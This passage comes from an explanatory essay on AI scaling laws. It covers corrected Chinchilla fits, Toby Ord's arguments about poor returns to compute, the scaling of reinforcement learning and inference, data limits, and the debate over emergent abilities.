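Those values were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 245 runs from a chart in the DeepMind paper, reading each loss from the colour of its dot, and found that the formula with those values fitted them badly. Rounding caused much of the misfit. Writing the data exponent as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The rest arose because the fitting program stopped before finding the best values, as the DeepMind team later confirmed. The same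 fault made the DeepMind paper's error bars so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

The corrected fit, which leaves out five outlying runs, is E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. It puts the optimal ratio at about 20 training tokens per parameter. The original fit put it at about 70, although the same team had trained Chinchilla on 20. In the corrected fit, limited model size adds 0.05 nats to Gopher's loss and limited training data adds 0.13, while each adds about 0.08 to Chinchilla's.

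### The price of halving the reducible loss

Reducible loss is the sum of the two penalties. When developers divide their compute in the best way, moving a little of it from model to text gains nothing, and this requires αA/N^α to equal βB/D^β. The two penalties then shrink at the same rate. Since compute is about 6ND, that rate is

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α + β))

as *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also has it. The published exponents give 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or 0.154. Halving the reducible loss then takes 2^(1/0.154) times the compute, which is about 90. The corrected exponents give 0.178, and a price of about 50.

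| Fit | Floor (nats) | Compute exponent | Compute to halve the loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | none | 0.050 | about 1,000,000 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.154 | about 90 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.178 | about 50 times |
| The same, keeping the five outliers | 1.89 | 0.196 | about 35 times |

Most of the drop from a million to 50 comes from subtracting the floor. The next table shows the corrected formula's results over a millionfold increase in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' largest fixed budget was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, so the last two rows extrapolate a long way.

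| Compute (FLOP) | Total loss | Reducible loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.55 | 0.74 | 7.8% |
| 10^22 | 2.14 | 0.32 | 11.8% |
| 10^24 | 1.96 | 0.14 | 14.1% |
| 10^26 | 1.88 | 0.06 | 15.3% |

For the same models, total loss falls by 26% and reducible loss by 91%. No amount of compute could halve the total loss of 2.55, because half of it is 1.28, which is below the floor. Each hundredfold increase in compute removes 56% of the remaining reducible loss. On this fit, even a perfect predictor would give the right token a typical probability of only 16.2%, and a model trained with 10^26 FLOP has little left to gain at predicting this kind of text.

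That last inference depends heavily on the fitted floor. A low floor with a gentle slope can fit the same results almost as well as a high floor with a steep slope, so *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) treats errors in the two as linked. In the table of fits, the exponent rises with the floor. Five of the 245 runs, all with very little training text for the model's size, are enough to move the floor from 1.82 to 1.89, a shift of more than twice its standard error of 0.03.

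A model with a total loss of 1.96 is 0.27 nats above the original floor, 0.14 above the corrected one and 0.07 above the one estimated with the outliers included, so estimates of how much further its loss can fall differ almost fourfold. In separate experiments, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found floors between 1.89 and 1.96 for three ways of training on limited text. If all three would predict perfectly given unlimited text and compute, those floors should be identical.

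### Ord's scaling paradox

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, Toby Ord says that the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, measured as 1 divided by the loss, based on the 2020 exponents. The number of parameters required grows as the 13th power and the amount of data as the 11th. He calls this "poor but predictable scaling". He says progress per year has been impressive because companies could increase their spending so quickly, but progress per dollar has probably been getting worse on most measures.

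Ord's measure has a weakness that Kaplan and colleagues had already pointed towards. They imagined adding a string of random tokens to every text, which would raise every model's loss by the same amount. If that amount were 3 nats, the fall from 6 to 3 that Ord reads off their chart would become a fall from 9 to 6, and accuracy as he measures it would rise by half instead of doubling, although the models hadn't changed. Kaplan and colleagues thought that distance from the noise would be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in that distance might bring a significant gain in quality. Ordinary text is also partly unpredictable, which affects Ord's measure in the same way.

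If accuracy is defined as 1 divided by the reducible loss, the compute required grows as the 5.6th power of accuracy on the corrected fit and the 6.5th power on the original. On the corrected fit, doubling accuracy takes about 50 times as much compute. Returns are still poor by this measure, but the compute required grows much more slowly than the 20th power of accuracy.

Reducible loss can also mislead, by overstating the gains from scaling. Between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, accuracy measured this way more than doubles, while the typical probability of the right token rises only from 14.1% to 15.3%. We can't infer from either figure whether a user would notice a large difference or none.

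Ord also argues that the DeepMind results make things worse, if anything, because the best results on their log-log chart of loss against compute form a curve rather than a straight line. He concludes that the resources required grow faster than polynomially. This is true for total loss, but a floor on loss bends the curve even when reducible loss follows a perfect power law. Under the corrected formula, compute grows as about the 19th power of his measure of accuracy at 10^20 FLOP, the 37th at 10^22 and the 168th at 10^26. Throughout this range, it grows as the 5.6th power of the reciprocal of reducible loss.

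The curve may bend more than the floor explains. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate straight lines to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of their best results and got different projections from each, which they left for later work to explain. Ord also claims that better algorithms lower only the constant in front of the power law. This is open to doubt, because *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a design that improved the exponent and kept the gain at eight times the largest compute used in the fit.

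### Forecasts beyond the fitted range

Scaling laws can forecast loss accurately across a few orders of magnitude of compute. Marin's *About Delphi*, which describes an openly published family of models, reports a forecast that the team registered before it saw the result. The team predicted the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters and 10^23 FLOP of training to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the run itself. If Delphi's loss divides between floor and penalties roughly as in the corrected DeepMind formula, the error in the reducible part is about 2%, which is still very good. The run used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest runs of 2025.

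Other tests have had worse results. *Skaling* (2026) fitted the DeepMind formula to a large grid of training runs, and the formula's average error rose from about 0.8% inside the fitted range to 2.5% far outside it. When the fit used only an L-shaped part of the grid, the error far outside the range reached nearly 10%. An alternative formula reduced that error to under 2%, but when fitted to the full grid, it was hardly more accurate than the original far outside the range.

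An error in the estimated exponent compounds as the forecast extends to more compute. If the exponent is off by 0.01, the forecast of reducible loss is off by about 7% after three orders of magnitude and 15% after six.

All of these experiments used far less than 10^26 FLOP. They support extrapolating the curve by two or three orders of magnitude at a time, with new checks at each step. They are much weaker evidence about the next five or ten orders of magnitude, which some arguments for a ceiling depend on.

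### What sets the exponents?

An explanation of the exponents would help with such long extrapolations. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of the exponent for how loss falls with more training data in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*.

Their idea is that a model with more text can make use of words further back. The link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^−c. In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent links of a size around P^(−1/2), and a model can't learn a real link weaker than that. The furthest distance it can use is therefore about P^(1/2c). Seeing further back makes the next token easier to predict, and the uncertainty still to be removed falls as n^−g. Putting the two together,

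L − E ∝ P^(−g/2c)

Both g and c are properties of the text, so the formula has no free parameters. Cagnetta and colleagues measured them in TinyStories, a set of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The predicted slopes closely matched the slopes of the loss curves for models they trained on each dataset.

The result is impressive but narrow. Both text collections are tiny compared with those used to train commercial models, and the theory applies only when the amount of text is the limiting factor. It also assumes that a model quickly learns whatever lies within its usable distance, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect not to hold for shallow networks. The compute exponent depends on both α and β, but the theory explains only the exponent for data.

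*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) traces the power-law form to Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. It leaves the values of the exponents to future theories.

If language fixes the exponents, scaling alone can't steepen the curve. The three training methods in *Pre-training under infinite compute* differed in how much they got out of a given amount of text, yet their data exponents all lay between 0.23 and 0.24, which is some evidence that language does fix them. The design with the better compute exponent is evidence that architecture matters too, because its advantage was similar on two different datasets. The text probably determines much of the slope, and architecture some of it.

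### When fresh text runs short

All the calculations so far assume that developers can find enough new text to match their compute. Using one of their methods, Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with a trillion parameters, trained with 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, needs 26.5 trillion tokens. A model ten times as large would need 292 trillion tokens and about 110 times the compute. But text on the web grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially, according to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025).

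Under the corrected formula, when compute is divided optimally between model size and training text, the model's limited size accounts for about 51% of the reducible loss and limited text for the other 49%. If the supply of text stopped growing and developers used each token only once, enlarging the model could never remove more than that 51%. With enough fresh text, the same improvement would take about 50 times the compute, and another 50-fold increase would cut the remaining reducible loss by the same proportion.

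Developers can train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that a few passes through a dataset give a loss only negligibly higher than training on the same amount of new text. Repetition kept giving worthwhile gains up to about 16 passes, after which returns fell very fast. In some models trained for 44 passes, the loss began to rise partway through. If four passes are nearly as good as four times the text, and the need for text grows as the square root of compute, repetition allows about a sixteenfold increase in compute, or a little over one order of magnitude.

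Past some point, repeating training text does harm, because the model starts to memorise the text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a term for this overfitting to the scaling law. Under their formula, developers should stop repeating at that point and use the compute for a larger model. They also found that strong weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, cut the overfitting term by about 70%. The best weight decay when text is scarce is about ten times the usual setting, so some of the damage in earlier experiments may have come from settings that suited plentiful text.

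Paraphrasing text is another way to extend a dataset. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a single law to repeated and paraphrased text using models of 14 and 30 million parameters, then tested it on models of up to 600 million. The typical error on the larger models was about 8% of the loss, though the paper describes the law as transferring cleanly. Under the 2020 exponent, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 11%, so an 8% error could hide most of that improvement. The largest of these models is also less than a hundredth the size of Chinchilla.

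## Do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning scale better?

Pretraining is only one way to use compute. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* says that in late 2024 the growth of pretraining stalled and developers began to put increasing amounts of compute into reinforcement learning and inference. Each of these has its own returns to compute, so premise 1 could be true of pretraining but false of AI development as a whole. Adding reinforcement learning to a model that lacked it is a change of method, but giving more compute to reinforcement learning already in place counts as scaling alone.

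In reinforcement learning, a model that has finished pretraining attempts problems whose answers a program can check. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had their models try each problem 16 times. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts succeed. The average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below it. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

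A reasoning model spends inference compute mainly on its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. A chain ten times as long takes roughly ten times the compute, but it lets the model try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Reinforcement learning makes long chains useful. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (October 2025) compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably derived from it. With the same number of tokens, the reasoning model was only slightly better. But it could also make good use of chains about 30 times as long, which brought most of the gain.

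### The o1 chart

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did far better on common mathematics and science tests than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the difference to reasoning training rather than to a lot more training compute. However, o1 needed more compute when people used it. ARC Prize found that o1 took 70 hours to work through 400 of its visual puzzles, which GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes.

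OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, published with o1, charts the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, counting only its first answer to each problem. One panel plots accuracy against training compute and the other against the compute used in answering, with compute on a logarithmic scale in both. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord found a later version with relative figures, which confirm that each panel covers about a hundredfold increase.

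In the inference panel, a hundredfold increase in compute raises accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. In the training panel, the same increase raises accuracy only from about 33% to 66%, a slope Ord describes as almost exactly half that for inference. At 15 points per tenfold increase, going from 20% to 80% takes four tenfold increases, so reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times the compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute.

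The 10,000 figure is a round number. A rise from 33% to 66% is 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, so that gain would take about 4,300 times as much compute. Ord also uses a chart from the launch of o3, o1's successor, on which accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, which would put the multiple at about 7,400. The two charts agree fairly well, but they come from the same company and cover the same kind of contest problem.

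Ord has wider evidence for the inference slope. Sonnet 3.7 climbed at nearly the same rate on another version of AIME, and so did many of OpenAI's reasoning models on ARC Prize's puzzles. He notes that other combinations of model and test level off below 80% or have a different slope, often a worse one. For reinforcement learning, he knows of no training curves from OpenAI on any other test, so he can only compare finished models. o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and it needs about a third as many tokens to get the same score. That fits his rule, because half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2. GPT-5 also needs about a third as many tokens as o3, but this is weaker evidence because Ord infers the tenfold increase in GPT-5's reinforcement learning from the pattern he is testing.

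What the axes measure also matters. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* concludes that the training axis probably covers only reasoning training, because otherwise OpenAI would have had to make many versions of o1 with badly incomplete pretraining. A reader of the LessWrong post *o1 A Technical Primer* points out that the two axes probably cover very different absolute amounts of compute, because a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training but not on each answer.

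So a hundredfold increase in reasoning may cost far less than a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning. If, for illustration, the reinforcement learning cost $1 million and each answer cost one cent, multiplying the first by 10,000 would cost $10 billion, while multiplying the second by 100 would add 99 cents to each answer. Longer reasoning would be the cheaper way to get the same improvement until people had asked about ten billion questions. Someone who wants good answers to a few very hard questions would therefore choose longer reasoning, whichever is cheaper for a company with a billion users.

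### Ord's exchange rate

Ord then compares both kinds of scaling with pretraining. He cites two earlier estimates, by Andy Jones and by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, that a model needs about 1,000 times the inference compute to match the effect of 100 times the training compute. If reinforcement learning takes twice as many orders of magnitude of compute as inference, the three compare as follows.

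| Use of compute | Increase needed for the same gain | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100 times | 2 |
| Inference | 1,000 times | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000,000 times | 6 |

Up to GPT-4, each numbered GPT model used roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. By this reckoning, reinforcement learning scales far worse than pretraining, the method it was supposed to take over from.

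The million is much less certain than the 10,000 because it is the product of two rough ratios. Jones's estimate comes from programs that play board games. If the two slopes on the o1 chart differ by a factor of 1.8, as the 33% and 66% readings imply, the million becomes about 300,000. If better methods doubled the reinforcement-learning slope, the million would fall to 1,000. Ord calls the comparison an educated guess.

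However, reinforcement learning could plausibly have poor returns because it gives the model little information for the compute it uses. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token. In Khatri and colleagues' basic reinforcement learning setup, an attempt could run to about 14,000 tokens, and the model then learned only whether its answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining does.

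Scaling up reinforcement learning has nevertheless added relatively little to training costs, because it started with so little compute. Khatri and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute on reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model as on pretraining. If o1's reinforcement learning added 1% to the cost of pretraining, as Ord supposes, a tenfold increase raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times that cost. He estimates that by November 2025 developers had increased reinforcement-learning compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training.

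In the comparison between G/b and N, reinforcement learning gave developers more tenfold increases that they could easily afford, but a smaller gain from each. That advantage is temporary. A chart from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suggests that by July 2025 its Grok 4 model had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From there, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the whole of training 5.5 times as expensive, and the next multiplies the cost by almost ten again. Ord calculates that a further millionfold increase would take five years of the world's electricity and a million new data centres, each with as many chips as xAI used to train Grok 4 (200,000). He thinks another tenfold or hundredfold increase is feasible, but that cheap gains will end there.

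### A curve with a ceiling

OpenAI's chart says nothing about accuracy beyond its right-hand edge. Khatri and colleagues, working mostly at Meta, set out to find the shape of the whole curve. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) on training language models to solve mathematics problems, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters. They held back 1,000 of about 53,000 problems, and after every 100 steps of training they measured how often the model solved them. To these success rates they fitted

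R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the success rate after C units of reinforcement-learning compute, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The curve is S-shaped when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. Well past C_mid, the distance to the ceiling shrinks in proportion to C^−B, much as loss falls towards its floor.

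The middle of the curve can be very steep. Khatri and colleagues combined the best methods they found into a recipe called ScaleRL, which had a B of 2.01 in one set of comparisons. At that value, four times the compute takes a model from 20% to 80% of its eventual gain. This is much steeper than the o1 chart, though the percentages measure different things. ScaleRL's success rate had a ceiling of 0.61 ± 0.02, so under this formula no amount of reinforcement learning would get the model to solve 80% of the problems, whereas a logarithmic curve has no ceiling.

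The formula holds for a fixed model and fixed training problems, and three other changes raised its ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 for an early recipe. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, which fits Ord's view that reinforcement learning improves models through longer chains of thought. A much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, also had a much higher ceiling, and it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

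Better methods may raise the ceiling less than the jump from 0.52 to 0.61 suggests. When Khatri and colleagues reversed ScaleRL's design choices one at a time, most versions ended up near the same ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they approached it. Once the methods are sound, the ceiling may depend mostly on the model, the problems and the length of the reasoning. A developer who reached it would then need a bigger or better pretrained model, and would have to spend more on pretraining. Khatri and colleagues leave to later work how the ceiling depends on pretraining compute and the supply of problems.

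These experiments are far better controlled than a comparison of published charts, but they cover a narrow range. In the longest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly forecast the result at 100,000, which is only a doubling. They also left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits, so even the full run spans less than two orders of magnitude and can't confirm or refute a claim about a 10,000-fold increase in compute. The experiments do give a reason to distrust slopes taken from small runs, because some methods that looked better early on, such as using small batches of problems, fell behind later.

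### The cost of thinking longer

If the remaining gains come mainly from longer reasoning, users have to pay for that reasoning with every answer, whereas a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this argument, and agrees that where a model can solve a problem at all, more inference is often a more efficient use of compute than more reinforcement learning. It disputes the 10,000 figure and how long the cost burden lasts.

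Its main evidence on costs is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. OpenAI charges more per token for the newer model, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

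Some of that decline comes from cheaper chips. Much of the rest comes from training smaller models to imitate larger ones and from teaching models to reason more briefly. Epoch AI warns that these smaller models tend to be brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks, so the measured trend may overstate their abilities. It also warns that some abilities may need a minimum number of parameters. The decline also doesn't help anyone who wants a new ability as soon as it appears.

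Epoch AI objects that the 10,000 figure depends on a few points read off a chart with missing numbers, and that better algorithms can change the slope. ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of GRPO, an older method from DeepSeek, though at much lower compute than o1 and o3 used. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was such a small part of the total cost. These are good reasons not to project Ord's slope far into the future. But most of them concern better methods, so they are weak evidence that compute has higher returns when the methods stay fixed.

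Rising spending on inference is a sign of poor returns only if models are using more compute on the same tasks. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt separates this from models using more compute because they take on larger tasks. If a model uses ten times as much compute on a job that would take a person ten times as long, its cost relative to human labour hasn't changed. Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning lets models complete some tasks that their predecessors couldn't complete with any amount of inference, so converting its gains into an equivalent amount of inference compute leaves out part of the benefit.

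Ord commented on Epoch AI's analysis and set out his own position the same month in a forum discussion, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). He thinks compute scaling has driven much of AI progress since 2020 and expects it to become about half as important, though he doesn't rule out a new use of compute that would restore its importance. He expected a little slowing in 2026 and an appreciable amount only from 2027, so fast progress in 2026 is not strong evidence against his view. He also thinks benchmarks now overstate progress, because they consist largely of the kind of tasks reinforcement learning works on, which have checkable answers and matter to companies.

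### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

The shift away from pretraining is clearest in OpenAI's models. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, reports that Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5's pretraining then used less compute than GPT-4.5's, whereas continuing the earlier hundredfold increases would have taken about 10^27 FLOP.

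Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* makes the same estimate for training as a whole and attributes the lower compute to OpenAI's decision to focus on post-training, the stages after pretraining. GPT-5 was still a large advance. A separate Epoch AI comparison found dramatic gains on the leading benchmarks of the time from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and again from GPT-4 to GPT-5, though the two steps were measured on different benchmarks with no common scale.

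The case of GPT-5 shows that, in 2025, OpenAI expected more useful ability from a dollar of post-training than from another dollar of pretraining. It doesn't show that scaling had stopped working or that compute no longer mattered. It also isn't evidence that GPT-4.5's loss was higher than the scaling laws predicted, and Ord is neutral on whether those laws still hold. The estimate covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because the company's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

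Epoch AI therefore expected the drop to be temporary, with GPT-6 using more training compute than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI had worked out how to scale post-training productively. This also follows from costs, because if post-training kept growing tenfold, it would soon make up most of the total cost.

### When could more reasoning beat a logarithm?

The straight lines on the o1 chart may reflect the range of difficulty of the test's problems as much as the model itself. Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the expected benefit of working on it often grows roughly as the logarithm of the effort. For example, if the effort required is equally likely to fall within any order of magnitude, each tenfold increase in effort adds the same chance of success. He proposes a similar "law of logarithmic returns" for fields made up of many different problems. A mathematics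 contest is a small field of this kind. If 30% of its problems need between 1 and 10 units of reasoning and another 30% need between 10 and 100, accuracy will rise by 30 percentage points with each tenfold increase, until no unsolved problems remain.

*Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, a forum post, asks whether a system could do better when it has to make a plan and can't collect any new information. The simplest strategy is to generate k proposals and pick the best. Let X be the quality of one proposal and M(t) the average of e^(tX). The exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials, and the largest of k positive numbers is never more than their sum. So for any positive t,

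e^(t · E[best]) ≤ k · M(t)

and taking logarithms gives

E[best] ≤ (ln k + ln M(t)) / t

where E[best] is the expected quality of the best proposal. For a fixed t, the right-hand side grows only as the logarithm of k. If quality follows a normal distribution, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the best choice of t gives an even lower limit, √(2 ln k). A hundred proposals can then be expected to produce a best one at most 3.0 standard deviations above the mean. For ten thousand the limit is 4.3, and for a million it is 5.3.

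The proof requires M(t) to be finite, but it is infinite when extremely good proposals are not rare enough. If proposals ten times as good are only a hundred times as rare, a hundred times as many attempts would yield a best proposal about ten times as good, which is far better than logarithmic growth. Research ideas might follow this pattern, but the system would also have to recognise the exceptional proposal before trying it out.

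Working on one plan for longer can beat generating many separate ones, because each step can build on the last. But many plans branch like a game of chess. With ten options at every step, a hundred times the compute adds only two more steps. If good judgement cuts the options worth considering to three, the same increase adds about four steps. In both cases, the returns to compute are logarithmic as long as each step adds the same value. They are better than logarithmic only if later steps are worth more than earlier ones. For example, if each extra step tripled both the value of the plan and the compute the search needs, value would rise in proportion to compute.

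Chaotic systems such as the weather limit this kind of planning, because tiny errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. Each extra day of forecast requires measurements that are more precise by a constant factor, which more thinking cannot provide. The post's guess is that a year of thought about a decision is well into diminishing returns, that a century would hardly improve on it, and that more data would usually help more than further thought. An AI system that can run its programs or carry out experiments as it reasons is in a better position, because it can learn things from the results that it could not have worked out by thinking longer.

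## Does a small fall in loss mean a small gain in ability?

Premise 2 is that ability depends on loss and therefore grows as slowly as loss falls. These two claims need separate tests, because ability could depend entirely on loss and still rise steeply when loss falls only slightly.

### What an average can hide

Loss is an average over every token in a body of text, and only a few of those tokens are hard in a way that matters to a user. Suppose one token in a thousand is the decisive step in a difficult argument, and a new model gives the right token a 90% probability where the old model gave it 1%. Loss on those tokens falls by 4.5 nats, but average loss falls by only 0.0045. Under the corrected DeepMind formula, loss falls by about 0.08 nats between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, so this gain would account for about a twentieth of the improvement. Average loss would fall by the same amount if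 the model became very slightly better at guessing common words.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a model gives a particular answer to a question with probability e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its loss on that answer alone. ℓ can differ from the pretraining loss because some documents are harder to predict than others. If the training text contains nothing like the question, ℓ also depends on how well the model generalises, which can vary with its size.

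### From steady scores to sudden success

Most tests mark each answer as either right or wrong, and this alone can turn steady progress into a jump. Zhao gives the example of a hidden score that rises smoothly with the logarithm of a model's scale. If an answer earns a point only when the hidden score passes a threshold, the measured result jumps from 0 to 1. Questions in a real test differ in difficulty, which spreads the jump out into an S-curve. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that Owen (2024) found this shape on two large sets of test questions, and that his predictions improved as he fitted the curve to more models.

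A common version of the S-curve is the logistic curve, under which the odds of success grow as a power of compute:

p / (1 − p) = (C / C₅₀)^k

Here p is the chance of success, C₅₀ is the compute at which that chance is one half, and k sets how steep the curve is. The LessWrong writer on IQ estimated that success climbs from 10% to 90% over about one order of magnitude. That multiplies the odds by 81, so k is about 1.9. An imaginary model that starts with one success in 10,000 attempts would then improve like this:

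| Compute | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.01% |
| 10 units | 0.8% |
| 100 units | 40% |
| 1,000 units | 98% |

The hidden score rises by the same amount at every step. But someone who tested the first two models on 100 questions would probably see at most one or two right answers, and might conclude that the ability was far away. After 1,000 units, performance on this task can barely improve. The gain from each tenfold increase in compute (b in the comparison of G/b with N) therefore depends on where the model is on the task's curve.

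### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By their definition, nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected dozens of cases in which models did no better than guessing across several orders of magnitude of compute and then improved sharply.

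| Ability | Model | Training compute at which it appeared (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Answering truthfully where people often err (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |

Larger models may succeed at tasks that current models fail. GPT-3 did no better than chance on WiC even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded with about ten times the compute and no major change of design. Training methods can also fail in small models but work in larger ones. Training on written instructions hurt the performance of models trained with 7 × 10^21 FLOP or less, but helped at 10^23 FLOP.

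Wei and colleagues don't regard these thresholds as fixed, since better training text can lower them. Du and colleagues point out that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, trained with less compute, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jumps in ability come from how researchers score answers. If a model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability p^L. A model that gets each digit right half the time will produce a perfect five-digit answer 3% of the time. At 80% per digit the figure is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%. Accuracy per digit can therefore improve smoothly while the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply.

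"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden gains in ability come from how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. The sudden improvement became gradual when the score counted wrong tokens instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong. With many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance, which a short test can't detect. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, two pass-or-fail measures accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models had seemed to improve abruptly, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model assigns.

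If this account is right, changes in error per token could signal a coming ability before pass-or-fail scores do. But pass-or-fail scores may still be what matters, because a sum with four of five digits right is wrong, and an attack program with one faulty line may not run. For premise 2, it makes little difference whether the jump happens inside the model or only in what people can do with it.

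Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation also doesn't account for some of the evidence. Wei and colleagues had already found, on six emergent tasks, that the loss on the right answer improved in small models while accuracy stayed near chance. This fits the explanation, but it didn't let Wei and colleagues predict when accuracy would rise. They also argued that all-or-nothing scoring of a final answer can't explain why the intermediate steps suddenly become better than chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The models fell into separate clusters even when measured by their worst loss on any one token, which is continuous. Some had apparently learned to add longer numbers and others hadn't, with few in between.

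### How well loss predicts ability

Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They then plotted the models' scores on 12 tests against loss, rather than against compute or size. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which consist of exam questions and mathematical word problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Du and colleagues found the same threshold in the exam results when they measured the probability of the right choice instead of accuracy. Six of the eight steadily improving tests also use multiple-choice questions, so the format alone can't explain the plateau. Du and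 colleagues suspect that the four tests are harder. The value of 2.2 is specific to their text and tokenizer, so it can't be used to predict where other models would cross a threshold.

According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) later found that loss corresponds to ability across changes in model size, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. Scaling alone keeps the mix of data fixed, so this is good evidence for the first half of premise 2.

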